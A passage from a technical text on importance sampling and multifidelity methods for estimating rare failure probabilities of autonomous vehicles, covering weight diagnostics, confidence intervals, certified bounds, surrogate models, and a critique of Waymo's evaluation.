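An upper bound that is several times too high doesn't help much in choosing between two similar systems. In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues therefore use the network only to build the proposal. They skip the boxes, find the dominating points of the region that the network classifies as failures, and run the real system on the new samples. Only real failures count toward the estimate, so a misplaced boundary makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it. But the method loses the guarantee against missed modes because it assumes that the first batch of runs represents all the failures.

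*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) extends the work to a driving scenario in which one car cuts in front of an automated vehicle while another follows closely behind. It also tightens the upper bound by alternating between learning the region and collecting new runs near its dominating points. The second test adds random noise to images of traffic signs and measures how often a classifier misreads them.

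| Method | Cut-in: samples for 20% relative error | Cut-in: estimate ÷ reference | Signs: samples for 10% relative error | Signs: estimate ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 431,210 | 1 | 18.2 million | 1 |
| Deep Importance Sampling | 178,832 | 1.01 | 418,983 | 1.02 |
| Upper bound | 32,044 | 5.33 | 118,370 | 14.26 |
| Upper bound, repeated batches | 40,231 | 2.49 | 199,372 | 9.54 |

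Deep Importance Sampling reduced the number of samples by a factor of 43 for the traffic signs but only 2.4 for the cut-in. These factors don't account for training the network or finding the dominating points. The upper bounds needed fewer samples partly because a larger probability is easier to estimate to a given relative error.

The close agreement for traffic signs is weaker evidence than it looks. The misreading rate was about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, and according to the paper, the reference values came from a million plain runs. A sample that size would contain only five or six errors, so the reference could easily be off by 40%. The upper bounds also aren't guaranteed to hold here, because more noise in every pixel doesn't always make a sign harder to read. For example, adding the same amount to each pixel only brightens the image.

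For the signs, the search took 72 hours to find 100 dominating points and stopped far short of the full number, so the estimate is accurate only if the remaining points contribute little.

### When a mode can safely be left out

The case that Bai and colleagues make for leaving out such points rests on an error bound. Let μ₁ be the probability of the failures that the proposal targets, μ₂ the probability of the rest, and π₂ the chance that one draw from the proposal lands among the rest. They prove that with probability at least 1 − ε, the relative difference between the estimate and μ is at most

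μ₂/μ + √(V₁/(Nμ₁²(ε − Nπ₂)))

where V₁ is the variance of one run's contribution from the targeted failures, and N must be small enough that Nπ₂ stays below ε. The second term shrinks with more runs, as long as a draw from the omitted modes remains very unlikely. The first term does not shrink.

For the steering example with 10,000 runs and ε = 0.05, the bound is 50% plus 9.5%. The next table shows what happens when the omitted failures are farther from the origin and the proposal stays at 4.

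| Omitted failures lie below | Share of μ omitted | Runs the variance formula requires for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 50% | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| −4.5 | 9.7% | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| −5 | 0.9% | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| −6 | 0.003% | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |

In practice, the last two proposals give good estimates from a few hundred runs, even though the variance formula gives all four a variance far too large to be useful. This is because no realistic experiment will include an omitted failure, and those failures hardly affect μ.

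In Glasserman and Wang's similar example, the lower side's share of the probability is roughly exp(−0.41m) for a sum of m terms, which is about 2% for 10 terms and 4 in a million for 30. Bai and colleagues compared the one-tilt and two-tilt estimators with 10,000 samples each, for sums of 10 to 100 terms, and got very similar results.

They call an estimator *strongly probabilistically efficient* if its likely relative error goes to zero as failures get rarer, with a sample size that grows more slowly than any power of 1/μ. *Weak* probabilistic efficiency requires only that the likely relative error stay below 100%. If one failure is more likely than any other, tilting toward it is enough for strong efficiency. If several are tied, the mixture must in general include them all. The original steering estimate, which was half the true value, meets only the weak criterion. An error of that size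 is acceptable if the release limit is 10⁻³, but not if it is 5 × 10⁻⁵.

To leave out modes safely, the analyst must know that the search found the most likely failure and that the remaining modes have a small combined probability. Mixed-integer programming can prove the first condition for a small network, but an ordinary search cannot. The second depends on how many modes there are. A thousand separate modes at distance 5 have a combined probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, nine times that of a single mode at distance 4. The theorem assumes a finite number of dominating points and holds in the limit as failures become rarer, so it doesn't rule out this case at the analyst's actual threshold.

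With two inputs, knowing how far any undiscovered failures are from the origin can be enough to show that they are very unlikely. If a proof shows that they are all at least 6 away, their combined probability is at most exp(−18), or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. With the 784 pixels of a small image, nearly every nominal draw is farther than 6 from the origin, so the same proof would give no useful bound.

Without such knowledge, the analyst can still apply the 3/N rule to plain runs. Showing that the missed modes account for less than 10% of μ takes about 30/μ runs without an unexpected failure. This is nearly a third of the 100/μ runs that plain Monte Carlo needs to estimate μ.

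## Checking the weights and stating an interval

Checking the weights takes almost no extra computation and can reveal many faults, though not a missed failure mode. Suppose an analyst makes 1,000 draws from a proposal and 50 of them fail. Of these failures, 49 have a weight of 0.001 and one has a weight of 0.05. The table compares this run with one in which a safe draw happened to replace the failure with weight 0.05.

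| | With the heavy draw | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of μ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Standard error | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Relative error | 51% | 14% |
| Effective sample size of the failures | 3.8 | 49 |
| Share of the largest weight | 51% | 2% |

If the proposal produces an average of one heavy failure and 49 light ones per 1,000 draws, the true μ is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, and the second run's estimate is half of that, even though the run looks better on every measure of precision. About 37% of experiments of this size would contain no heavy draw.

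### Mean weight, effective sample size and largest weight

The mean weight p(x)/q(x) over all draws, including safe ones, should be close to 1 if the proposal can produce every outcome that the nominal distribution can. A mean weight of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.02 suggests a mistake in one of the density formulas.

The check is weak when the weights of the safe draws vary a lot. For a standard normal input that fails above 4 and a proposal centred at 4, nearly all the nominal probability lies where the proposal rarely samples. The mean weight of 1,000 draws is typically around 0.3, even though the estimate of μ is good. In this example, self-normalized importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, typically gives an estimate about three times too high.

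If a defensive mixture takes 10% of its draws from the nominal distribution, the standard error of the mean weight is below 3/√N, or 0.03 for 10,000 draws. But those nominal draws account for almost all of the mean weight. If the computed density of the other component is 25% too high, the estimated failure probability is about 20% too low, yet the mean weight is still near 1.

The effective sample size (ESS) should be computed from the failing draws only. The computed relative error is then exactly √(1/ESS − 1/N), so a 10% error takes about 100 effective failures, just as plain Monte Carlo takes about 100 actual failures. The ESS therefore provides no diagnostic information beyond what the standard error already provides.

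The same formula can be badly misleading when computed over all draws. Plain Monte Carlo gives every draw a weight of 1, so its effective sample size is N even if no run failed. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the problem to the formula's derivation. The original definition compares the variance of the weighted estimate with that of an estimate from target-distribution draws, but the common approximation drops the function being averaged, here the failure indicator. The approximate value always lies between 1 and N, so it cannot reveal an infinite variance or show that a proposal beats plain sampling. With the proposal centred at 4, 450 draws give an estimate as precise as 3.2 million nominal draws would, yet the formula usually gives an effective sample size below 10.

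The formula also doesn't account for where the samples lie. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) therefore adds an effective number of proposals for methods that sample from several proposals at once, because some of those proposals may have collapsed onto the same region.

*Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) records the effective sample size and the largest weight's share of the total. Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed this share as a measure of quality. Keeping it at or below 1%, for example, requires at least 100 failures. The run with the largest weight can also be replayed. The usual repair is to add a component to the proposal distribution near that failure and draw a fresh sample.

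### Estimating the tail of the weights

The largest weights in a sample give some indication of the larger ones that have not occurred yet. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of 0.2N and 3√N. If its shape parameter k is positive, the probability of a weight above t shrinks like t^(−1/k) for large t. The variance is finite if k is below 0.5. The fitted value, k̂, also gives a rough minimum sample size, 10^(1/(1−k̂)):

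| k̂ | Minimum sample | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | Border between finite and infinite variance |
| 0.7 | 2,200 | Highest value at which the computed error is reliable after smoothing |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | Bias makes the computed error too small |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | Impractical |

For samples of fewer than about 2,000 draws, Vehtari and colleagues lower the limit on k̂ from 0.7 to 1 − 1/log₁₀N, which is 0.67 for 1,000 draws and 0.5 for 100. They tested the 0.7 limit on cross-validation of statistical models for 105 proteins. The computed errors were accurate when k̂ was below 0.7 but not above it. Extra draws help less when the tail is heavy. At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws, instead of the usual four.

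The estimate k̂ is useful even when the weights are provably bounded. In one test, Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a heavy-tailed proposal for a normal target. The weights were bounded for any number of dimensions, but in 128 dimensions only a few draws had non-negligible weights. In 1,024 dimensions the bound was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, so the sample behaved as if the weights were unbounded, as k̂ indicated.

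For a failure probability, the fit should use only the weights of the failing draws. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) describes an earlier version of the method, which handles functions that can be zero by multiplying each weight by √(1 + h²), where h is the function being averaged. For a failure indicator, this multiplies failing weights by about 1.4 and leaves safe ones unchanged. With the proposal centred at 4, the largest weights all belong to safe draws, so k̂ would be well above 1 even though the estimate is good.

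Using only the failures leaves less data for estimating k̂. With 50 failures, the fit uses the ten largest weights, and the limit on k̂ falls to 0.41. In the example above, nine of those ten weights are identical, so k̂ is meaningless. A reliable estimate of k̂ probably requires several hundred failures.

A sample can also be too small to reach the heavy part of the tail. The overly narrow normal proposal from the cross-entropy example, with mean 4.23 and standard deviation 0.22, has a true k of 0.95. But in 1,000 draws, almost all the largest failing weights come from just above the threshold of 4, where they are harmless, so k̂ will usually look fine. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can be constructed, but had not encountered any in their simulations and applications.

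### Repetitions and a trial event

Repeating the whole procedure, including fitting the proposal, with new random seeds tests the standard error directly. If ten estimates vary by 50% but each has a reported relative error of 14%, the reported error is wrong. In the example, the chance that none of ten repetitions includes a heavy draw is about 1 in 22,000. Repetition does not help when every run misses the same failures.

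The analyst should average the repetitions with equal weight. Weighting them by precision, as statisticians often do, would give the most weight to the low estimates, because here those have the smallest standard errors. The run without the heavy draw would count about 54 times as much as the run with it, and the combined estimate would be 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 7.4 × 10⁻⁵.

The last check is to use the same code and proposal to estimate a probability that is already known. For the proposal aimed at 4, this could be the probability that the input exceeds 4, which is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. This estimate also comes out 20% too low, which reveals the density error that the mean weight did not reveal. The check tests the sampling and weighting but not the simulator or the search for failures.

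### Why the usual interval covers too little

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. It assumes that estimates are roughly normally distributed and that the computed standard error is close to the true one. In the example, every experiment without a heavy draw gives an interval that ends near 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the interval contains the true value in only about 63% of experiments. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true value are too low. With 10,000 draws there are about ten heavy failures, and coverage rises to about 93%.

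A release decision needs only an upper limit, which for 95% confidence is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. In the run without the heavy draw, this upper limit is 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, so the system would pass a release limit of 8 × 10⁻⁵ although the true value is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵. The upper limit is also above the true value in only 63% of experiments.

*Post-stratified importance sampling* (Yao and Tikhonov, 2026) gives three reasons for distrusting the computed standard error. First, the true variance may be infinite. Second, even if it is finite, a few extreme weights dominate its estimate more than they dominate the mean, because the variance uses squared weights. Third, self-normalized estimates have a bias that the variance does not include. A computed variance is always finite, so it cannot show that the true variance is infinite. In Stan's software tutorial *pareto diagnostics*, 4,000 draws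 from a distribution with no finite mean still produce a standard error of 1.5.

Yao and Tikhonov tested intervals for an ordinary average with 32 inputs and 10,000 draws. At k = 0.25, intervals from plain and from Pareto-smoothed weights had roughly the right coverage. At k = 0.75, both were severely overconfident. Their own method models the distribution of the weights and the average outcome at each weight, and the coverage of its intervals stayed close to the stated level. They caution that these Bayesian intervals don't guarantee that coverage, and the method failed on a model whose proposal missed most of the target. It has not yet been shown to work for failures as rare as one in 100,000.

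### Truncation, smoothing and the bootstrap

A common way to reduce an estimate's variance is to truncate large weights at √N times their average. In the example, the weights average about 1, so the limit is 32 and truncation changes nothing. Applying the same rule to the contributions I(x)w(x) instead cuts the heavy weight from 0.05 to 0.0031. The estimate then falls to 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, about half the true value, but looks precise because its standard error is only 0.75 × 10⁻⁵.

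Pareto smoothing replaces the largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted tail, none of them above the largest observed weight. Vehtari and colleagues found that it produces less bias than truncation, and the bias is negligible when k̂ is below 0.7. Smoothing is therefore the better choice when there are enough failures to fit the tail. With either method, the analyst should also report the raw estimate, because the bias is usually downward, which makes a system look safer than it is.

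*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) limits the weights and then widens the interval to account for the nominal probability this removes, which is at most 1 minus the mean of the remaining weights. This allowance is too coarse for rare failures. If μ is about 10⁻⁵, the analyst would have to know the mean weight to within about 10⁻⁶, which takes 10¹² draws even if the weights have a standard deviation of only 1.

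The *bootstrap* draws many new samples of size N with replacement from the observed draws and uses the spread of the resulting estimates as the interval. With the heavy draw, it gives about 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, a sensible range. Without it, no resample can contain a heavy weight, so the interval is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ and misses the true value. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) found a similar weakness when resampling input data. Coverage was above 90% for normal inputs but far too low for heavy-tailed inputs with fewer than ten million samples.

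### Stopping early and reusing samples

All these intervals are valid only if the analyst fixed the proposal and the number of draws in advance. If the analyst instead samples until the computed relative error falls below 15%, the experiment stops after about 860 draws when no heavy draw appears and after about 11,500 when one appears early. Roughly 42% of experiments therefore stop near 860 draws with an estimate about half the true value. Choosing the proposal with the smallest computed error also biases the estimate low, because it favors samples that lack heavy draws.

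Reusing the fitting draws for the final estimate can bias the estimate. It can also make the interval too narrow, because the standard error doesn't account for the chance that a different first sample would have produced a different proposal. Drawing a fresh final sample of fixed size avoids both problems, and repeating the fit with new draws shows how much the fitted proposals differ.

### A certified upper bound

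If no failing draw can have a weight above a known limit W, the analyst can state an upper bound that holds at any sample size without assuming normality. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* derives such a bound. A *viable initial set* is a set of starting conditions from which a controller should keep a system within its specification. Engineers often compute the set from a simplified model, so some of its starting conditions may fail in a more accurate simulation. The procedure has four steps:

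1. Run the accurate simulator at selected starting conditions, mostly near the suspected boundary between safe and failed runs, and fit a statistical model to the results.
2. Enclose the predicted failures in a simple shape and define a distribution over it.
3. Form a defensive mixture that gives this distribution a share α, so that W = 1/(1 − α).
4. Draw N independent samples from the mixture and compute the bound.

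With probability at least 1 − β,

μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the contributions I(x)w(x). The proof divides the contributions by W, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and applies an existing inequality for such variables (the *empirical Bernstein bound*). The last term allows for heavy failures that never occurred in the sample. The bound therefore holds even if the fitted model missed a failure mode.

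This protection requires many runs when failures are rare. Suppose μ is 10⁻⁵ and the proposal is a mixture of 90% zero-variance distribution and 10% nominal distribution, so W is 10. After 10,000 runs, the estimate has a relative error of 0.3%, but the 95% bound is 0.0086, almost entirely because of the last term. Only about 1,000 of those runs came from the nominal distribution, and under the 3/N rule that is too few to rule out a missed mode with a probability of 0.003. Reducing the last term to 10⁻⁴ would take 860,000 runs, whereas 30,000 plain runs without a failure would support the same limit.

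A much lower W tightens the bound. If one can prove that no failure lies on the near side of the plane through the design point, failing draws from the normal proposal centred at 4 have weights of at most exp(−8), or 0.00034. With 10,000 draws, the bound is then typically about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, compared with a true value of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Such a proof is rarely available for a black-box system.

The paper tests the bound on two simulated systems. In an adaptive cruise control example, the initial set assumed braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car braked at only 3 m/s². The true failure probability was about 0.00845, and the new bound approached it faster than the plain Monte Carlo bound did. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, α was 0.15 and β was one in a million. A million runs gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain Monte Carlo and a reference value of about 0.0137. The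 fitted region missed some of the quadrotor's failures.

Neither system is a test of the method on rare failures. At a failure rate near 1%, plain Monte Carlo reaches a 10% relative error with roughly 10,000 runs. In the ideal case, the gap between the estimate and the upper bound shrinks like 1/N instead of 1/√N, but this is useful only once the last term is small.

The guarantee also requires exact densities for both distributions, independent draws from a mixture fixed beforehand, and a simulator that labels failures correctly. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, an assurance company that employs one of the method's developers, adds that the simulator and the nominal distribution must represent real operation well enough. DNV recommends replacing "we found no failures" with a quantified statement that lists these assumptions.

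### What a report should contain

A reader can judge an estimate only if the report gives enough detail to repeat the checks:

- **The quantity:** the software version, the definition of failure and its threshold, the unit (such as per encounter), and the nominal distribution with the data behind it.
- **The proposal:** its family, how the analyst fitted it, any limit on the weights, and whether it was fixed before the final sample.
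- **The final sample:** the number of draws, the rule for stopping, the number of failures, and the raw estimate with its standard error.
- **The interval:** the method, the confidence level, and whether it is one-sided. If the analyst truncated or smoothed any weights, the results with and without the change.
- **The weights:** the mean weight with its standard error, the effective sample size of the failures, the largest share, and k̂ with the number of weights used to fit it. A file with the weight of every failure lets readers recompute most of these.
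- **Repetitions and trials:** every estimate, including discarded ones, and the result for the event of known probability.
- **Coverage of failure modes:** the modes found, how the analyst searched for others, and the number of nominal runs without an unexpected failure.
- **The cost:** all simulator runs, including those for searching and fitting.

An honest report of the run with the heavy draw would give the estimate of 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, state that one draw supplies half of it, and call the result inconclusive. The weights imply that a 10% relative error needs about 26,000 draws, but that figure also depends mostly on the heavy draw. Replaying that draw and improving the proposal around it would probably take far fewer.

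## Cutting the number of expensive simulations with cheaper models

The earlier examples needed a few hundred to 10,000 runs to find a good proposal, which is practical at ten seconds per run. But a simulator that renders camera images and computes tyre forces may take ten minutes per run, so 1,000 runs would occupy one processor for a week. A *surrogate* is a fast approximate model that stands in for the slow simulation. It may be a formula fitted to earlier runs, or the same simulator with simpler physics. *Multifidelity* methods combine surrogates with the full simulation.

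The estimate stays unbiased if the surrogate is used only to choose where to sample, the full simulator determines whether each sampled run fails, and the proposal gives every possible failure a nonzero probability. If the surrogate is used to classify encounters as failures, its errors carry over into the estimate.

### Replacing the simulator

A surrogate can be badly wrong about safe encounters and still classify them correctly, but small errors near the failure boundary can greatly change the estimated failure probability. For the standard normal input that causes a failure above 4, a surrogate that puts the boundary at 4.1 underestimates the probability by 35%, and one that puts it at 3.9 overestimates it by 52%. Surrogate runs take so little compute that the analyst may make a hundred million of them and report a tiny standard error around the wrong value.

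Li and Xiu (2010) show in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* that a surrogate can be accurate overall and still give the wrong failure probability. In one of their examples, the performance function jumps from −1 to 0 halfway along a uniform input, and values below 0 are failures, so the true failure probability μ is one half. Polynomials of higher degree fit this function more closely on average, but they oscillate around 0 on the safe side, so the estimated failure probability stays near three quarters. The example is extreme because every safe run lies exactly on the threshold.

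Li and Xiu accept the surrogate's classification only when its output is more than a distance c from the threshold, and run the full simulator otherwise. They prove that the error in μ stays below ε if c exceeds e/√ε, where e is the surrogate's root-mean-square error. This bound is very conservative for rare failures. If μ is 10⁻⁴ and the analyst tolerates an error of 10⁻⁵, c has to be 316 times e. For a surrogate that predicts the time to collision with an e of 0.02 seconds, that means a buffer of 6.3 seconds around the 0.5-second threshold, which would include almost every encounter.

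A narrower buffer often works, but the analyst cannot be sure how narrow it can be. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) identifies this as the method's main drawback, because every draw inside the buffer requires a full run. An iterative version updates the estimate with successive full runs until it converges, but its accuracy still depends on the surrogate.

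### Using the surrogate only to choose the runs

Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues (2016), in *Multifidelity importance sampling*, keep the surrogate out of the final estimate. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) sets out their procedure:

1. Draw many encounters from the nominal distribution and run the surrogate on each.
2. Fit a mixture of normal distributions to the predicted failures.
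3. Draw new encounters from the mixture and run the full simulator on them.
4. Compute the usual weighted estimate from the full simulator's results.

Peherstorfer and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased even without a guarantee on the surrogate's accuracy. They report speedups of up to several orders of magnitude over importance sampling with the full model alone. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) adds the usual covering condition, which a normal mixture always meets. But if the surrogate missed a failure mode, a typical estimate will still be too low, as in the steering example.

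Suppose failures have probability 10⁻⁴, and a fast model flags a region that has probability 10⁻³ and contains 95% of the failures. Ten million runs of the fast model determine the region's probability to within about 1%. If the analyst runs the full simulator only on flagged encounters, 9.5% of the runs fail, each with a weight of 0.001. About 950 runs then give a 10% relative error, compared with a million for plain Monte Carlo. However, the estimate averages 9.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 5% too low, because it leaves out failures outside the region.

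Taking a share of the runs from outside the region, much like a defensive mixture, removes the bias. It also brings in rare failures with very large weights:

| Where the full runs go | Failures within reach | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged region only | 95% | 950, around a value 5% too low |
| 90% flagged, 10% everywhere else | 100% | 500,000 |
| 12% flagged, 88% everywhere else | 100% | 64,000 |
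| 58% flagged, 42% in a band just outside | 99.9% | 2,500 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 100% | 1 million |

As with the defensive mixture in the steering example, most experiments still miss these failures. An experiment with 1,000 runs, 100 of them outside the region, has only a 0.05% chance of finding one.

The fourth row is based on the assumption that nearly all the failures missed by the cheap model lie in a band that a slightly looser threshold would have flagged. This band has a probability of 0.009. Sampling it separately takes 1,550 extra runs and reduces the bias to 0.1%. If the missed failures are scattered elsewhere, sampling the band does not help.

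A better surrogate reduces the number of final runs but takes more runs to build. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) treats this as a trade-off. Suppose 200 training runs give the 9.5% failure rate above, and the final sample needs 950 runs, for a total of 1,150. If another 1,000 training runs raise the failure rate to 50%, the final sample needs only 100 runs, but the total rises to 1,300. The more accurate surrogate is then worth building only if the analyst will use it again.

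An analyst with several fast models can build a proposal from each. Kramer, Marques and colleagues (2019), in *Multifidelity probability estimation via fusion of estimators*, combine the resulting estimates into a single unbiased estimate whose mean squared error is no larger than that of any of them.

### Gaussian processes and the choice of the next run

A *Gaussian process* is a surrogate that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It treats the unknown values of the performance function f as jointly normal, with a correlation near 1 for similar encounters and near 0 for dissimilar ones. After some runs with results y, measured from the prior average, the prediction for a new encounter x is normal with

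m(x) = kᵀK⁻¹y and s(x)² = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

where m is the mean (again measured from the prior average), s is the standard deviation, K contains the covariances among the runs, k contains those between x and the runs, and k(x, x) is the prior variance. Once the prior average is added back to m, the predicted probability of failure at x is

π(x) = Φ((γ − m(x))/s(x))

For example, assume a prior average time to collision of 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, a threshold of 0.5 seconds, and a single run that gave 1 second.

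| Correlation of the new encounter with that run | Predicted time | Standard deviation | π(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same encounter) | 1.0 s | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 s | 0.87 s | 21% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 s | 1.73 s | 19% |
| 0 | 3.0 s | 2.0 s | 11% |

The product π(1 − π) measures the uncertainty in the process's prediction of whether x fails. It is largest, at 0.25, when failure and safety are equally likely. Sinha and colleagues prove that its average over the nominal distribution is an upper bound on the variance of the process's estimate of μ. They choose each new run to reduce this average as much as possible. The chosen runs tend to lie near the predicted boundary, far from earlier runs, and among encounters that are common under p.

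### Training and estimating with the same runs

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses every full run both to train the surrogate and to estimate the failure probability, whereas most methods of this kind divide the runs between the two. In each round, the method fits a Gaussian process, computes π for ten million nominal draws, and places a small normal density on each draw with a weight of π^0.97. The next proposal is the sum of these densities mixed with a slowly shrinking share of the nominal distribution. The method then runs the full model on five draws from this proposal and starts the next round.

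The estimate adds a correction to the surrogate's failure probability, which is estimated from a huge number of draws that each take little compute. The correction is the weighted average difference between the real and predicted outcomes of the full runs.

| Test problem | Inputs | μ | Full runs until the estimate was accurate | Plain Monte Carlo, 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie function, easier threshold | 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 100 | 50,000 |
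| Herbie function, harder threshold | 2 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 200 | 1.1 million |
| Four-branch function | 2 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ | a few hundred | 140,000 |
| Bending of a loaded beam | 4 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 75 | 290,000 |
| Twisting of a shaft | 5 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | under 100 | 21 million |

On the Herbie function, an earlier Gaussian-process method consistently gave estimates that were too high. Methods that split the runs between training and estimation were inaccurate at every split tested. The five starting runs missed three of the four failure regions, but the new method had found all four by the 45th run.

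The savings are large, but all the test problems are closed-form formulas with at most five inputs. A driving program has many inputs, and its performance function has jumps. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that their method scales poorly with the number of inputs and that such jumps may slow its convergence.

The correction also does less than it appears to, because a Gaussian process without a noise term exactly reproduces the outcomes of the runs it was fitted to. The correction is therefore zero on those runs, and at most the newest batch can contribute to it. The paper describes the resulting estimate as unbiased, but it is essentially the surrogate's own estimate, with whatever bias the surrogate has. Computing the correction from runs not used in the fit would solve this.

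The paper's guarantee against missing a failure region holds only as the number of runs grows without limit. For example, if a share 0.3/√n of the runs in round n is drawn from the nominal distribution, 100 rounds of five runs include only about 28 nominal draws. If a separate failure region has probability 0.001, all of those draws would miss it 97% of the time.

### Replacing the camera with a model of its errors

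Simulated camera images differ from real ones, so a detector's mistakes in simulation may not match its mistakes on the road. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, therefore leave images out of the simulation. They train a small network, a *perception error model*, to predict the probability that a real detector notices a vehicle, given 14 variables such as the vehicle's type, position and degree of occlusion. They train it on 37,498 labelled obstacles in real traffic images. Leaving out rendering and image processing also reduces the computation for each simulation by a factor of about ten.

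In the test scenario, a car follows another at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind, and has to brake when the car ahead stops. A crash requires a long series of missed detections. The proposal distribution comes from a second network, which sets the detection probability based on the distance between the cars. The cross-entropy method trains this network in ten rounds of 100 runs, with the importance weights raised to the power 0.1 so that a few runs do not dominate the fit. The final 100 runs use the ordinary weights.

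| Method | Runs that crash | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo, 10,000 runs | 0% | 0 |
| Detection probability fixed at 50%, 100 runs | 77% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detection probability fixed at 50%, 1,000 runs | 75% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned proposal, 100 final runs | 52% | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed proposal produced the most crashes and by far the worst estimates, because it caused missed detections even when the cars were far apart. The learned proposal lowered the detection probability only at dangerous distances. Its estimate had a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ over ten repetitions, but there is no true value to compare the estimate with.

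Even a perfect proposal would give only the crash probability under the error model, because the weights correct for the learned proposal but not for differences between the error model and the real detector. Innes and Ramamoorthy assume that the predicted detection probabilities are accurate, and they note that weather and time of day also affect detection but are not among the 14 variables. Their model also cannot produce false detections.

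The assumption that matters most is that, given those variables, misses at successive time steps are independent. If a detector misses 1% of frames independently, the chance of 20 misses in a row is 10⁻⁴⁰. If the chance of a miss rises to 90% after each miss, perhaps because the sun is low, the chance of 20 in a row is 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.0014. So an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is not evidence that the real system is that safe.

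### Waymo's test on logged driving

Sinha and colleagues, all at Waymo, tested their method on 44,911 logged driving segments from a Waymo data set, with 32 simulated continuations of each. The performance function finds the smallest time to collision in each continuation and takes the 25th percentile of those 32 values. With a threshold of 0.43 seconds, 1% of the segments, about 449, count as failures. The faster model uses only 5 of the 32 continuations, so it needs 5/32 as much computation.

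A neural network summarizes each segment in 12 numbers, which are the inputs to the Gaussian process. Training uses the equivalent of 50 full evaluations, in three batches. The method then draws about 2,250 segments with probabilities proportional to π^2.5 and evaluates them all with the full model, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

| Method | Failing segments found | Relative error of the estimate |
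|---|---|---|
| Waymo's method, both models | 51% | 9% |
| Waymo's method, full model only | 39% | 10% |
| Gaussian process, training segments chosen at random, both models | 46% | 12% |
| Cross-entropy method | 10% | 21% |
| Importance sampling by predicted difficulty | 5% | 23% |
| "Monte Carlo" baseline | 5% | 37% |

The paper's main claims are that its method finds ten times as many failures as the Monte Carlo and difficulty-based baselines, with variances 15 and 6 times smaller, respectively. The table supports the first claim. The factor of 15 depends on an unusual Monte Carlo baseline, which gave the segments random scores and sampled them in proportion to those scores. Plain Monte Carlo with 2,250 segments has a relative error of 21%, so the method's variance is about five times smaller than plain Monte Carlo's. The difficulty-based and cross-entropy baselines were no better than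 plain Monte Carlo on this measure.

The faster model mainly helped find failures and hardly changed the precision of the estimate. The team chose the exponent 2.5 because it gave the lowest variance in a tuning study, so the reported precision may be somewhat overstated.

Waymo developed the method, supplied the data and ran the comparison. The test also provides little evidence about rare failures, because a 1% rate is high enough to measure by counting, and the team had in fact simulated all 44,911 segments to find the true rate. The result is a rate among logged segments, so it excludes kinds of encounters missing from the logs.

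### When a surrogate does not pay

A surrogate is rarely worth building if the simulator is fast. At 0.1 seconds per run, a million plain runs take 28 hours on one processor, which is probably less time than an engineer needs to build and check a surrogate.

With many inputs, a few hundred runs are too sparse for a Gaussian process to predict f between them. Waymo's reduction to 12 numbers avoids this only if those numbers capture the causes of the failures. *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2025) proposes a method for problems with 100 or more inputs. It uses the faster model's gradients to sample from a proposal distribution defined by that model. The faster model must be informative in all those dimensions, as a simplified physics model might be.

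The greatest danger is that the simpler model fails for different reasons from the full one. A model of braking distances will flag late, hard braking, but not encounters where spray hides the car ahead from the camera. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) stresses that the full model must decide what counts as a failure. This keeps false alarms out of the estimate, but it cannot recover failures outside the region the simpler model flags. If the flagged region in the earlier example held only 10% of the failures, the estimate would be 90% too low.

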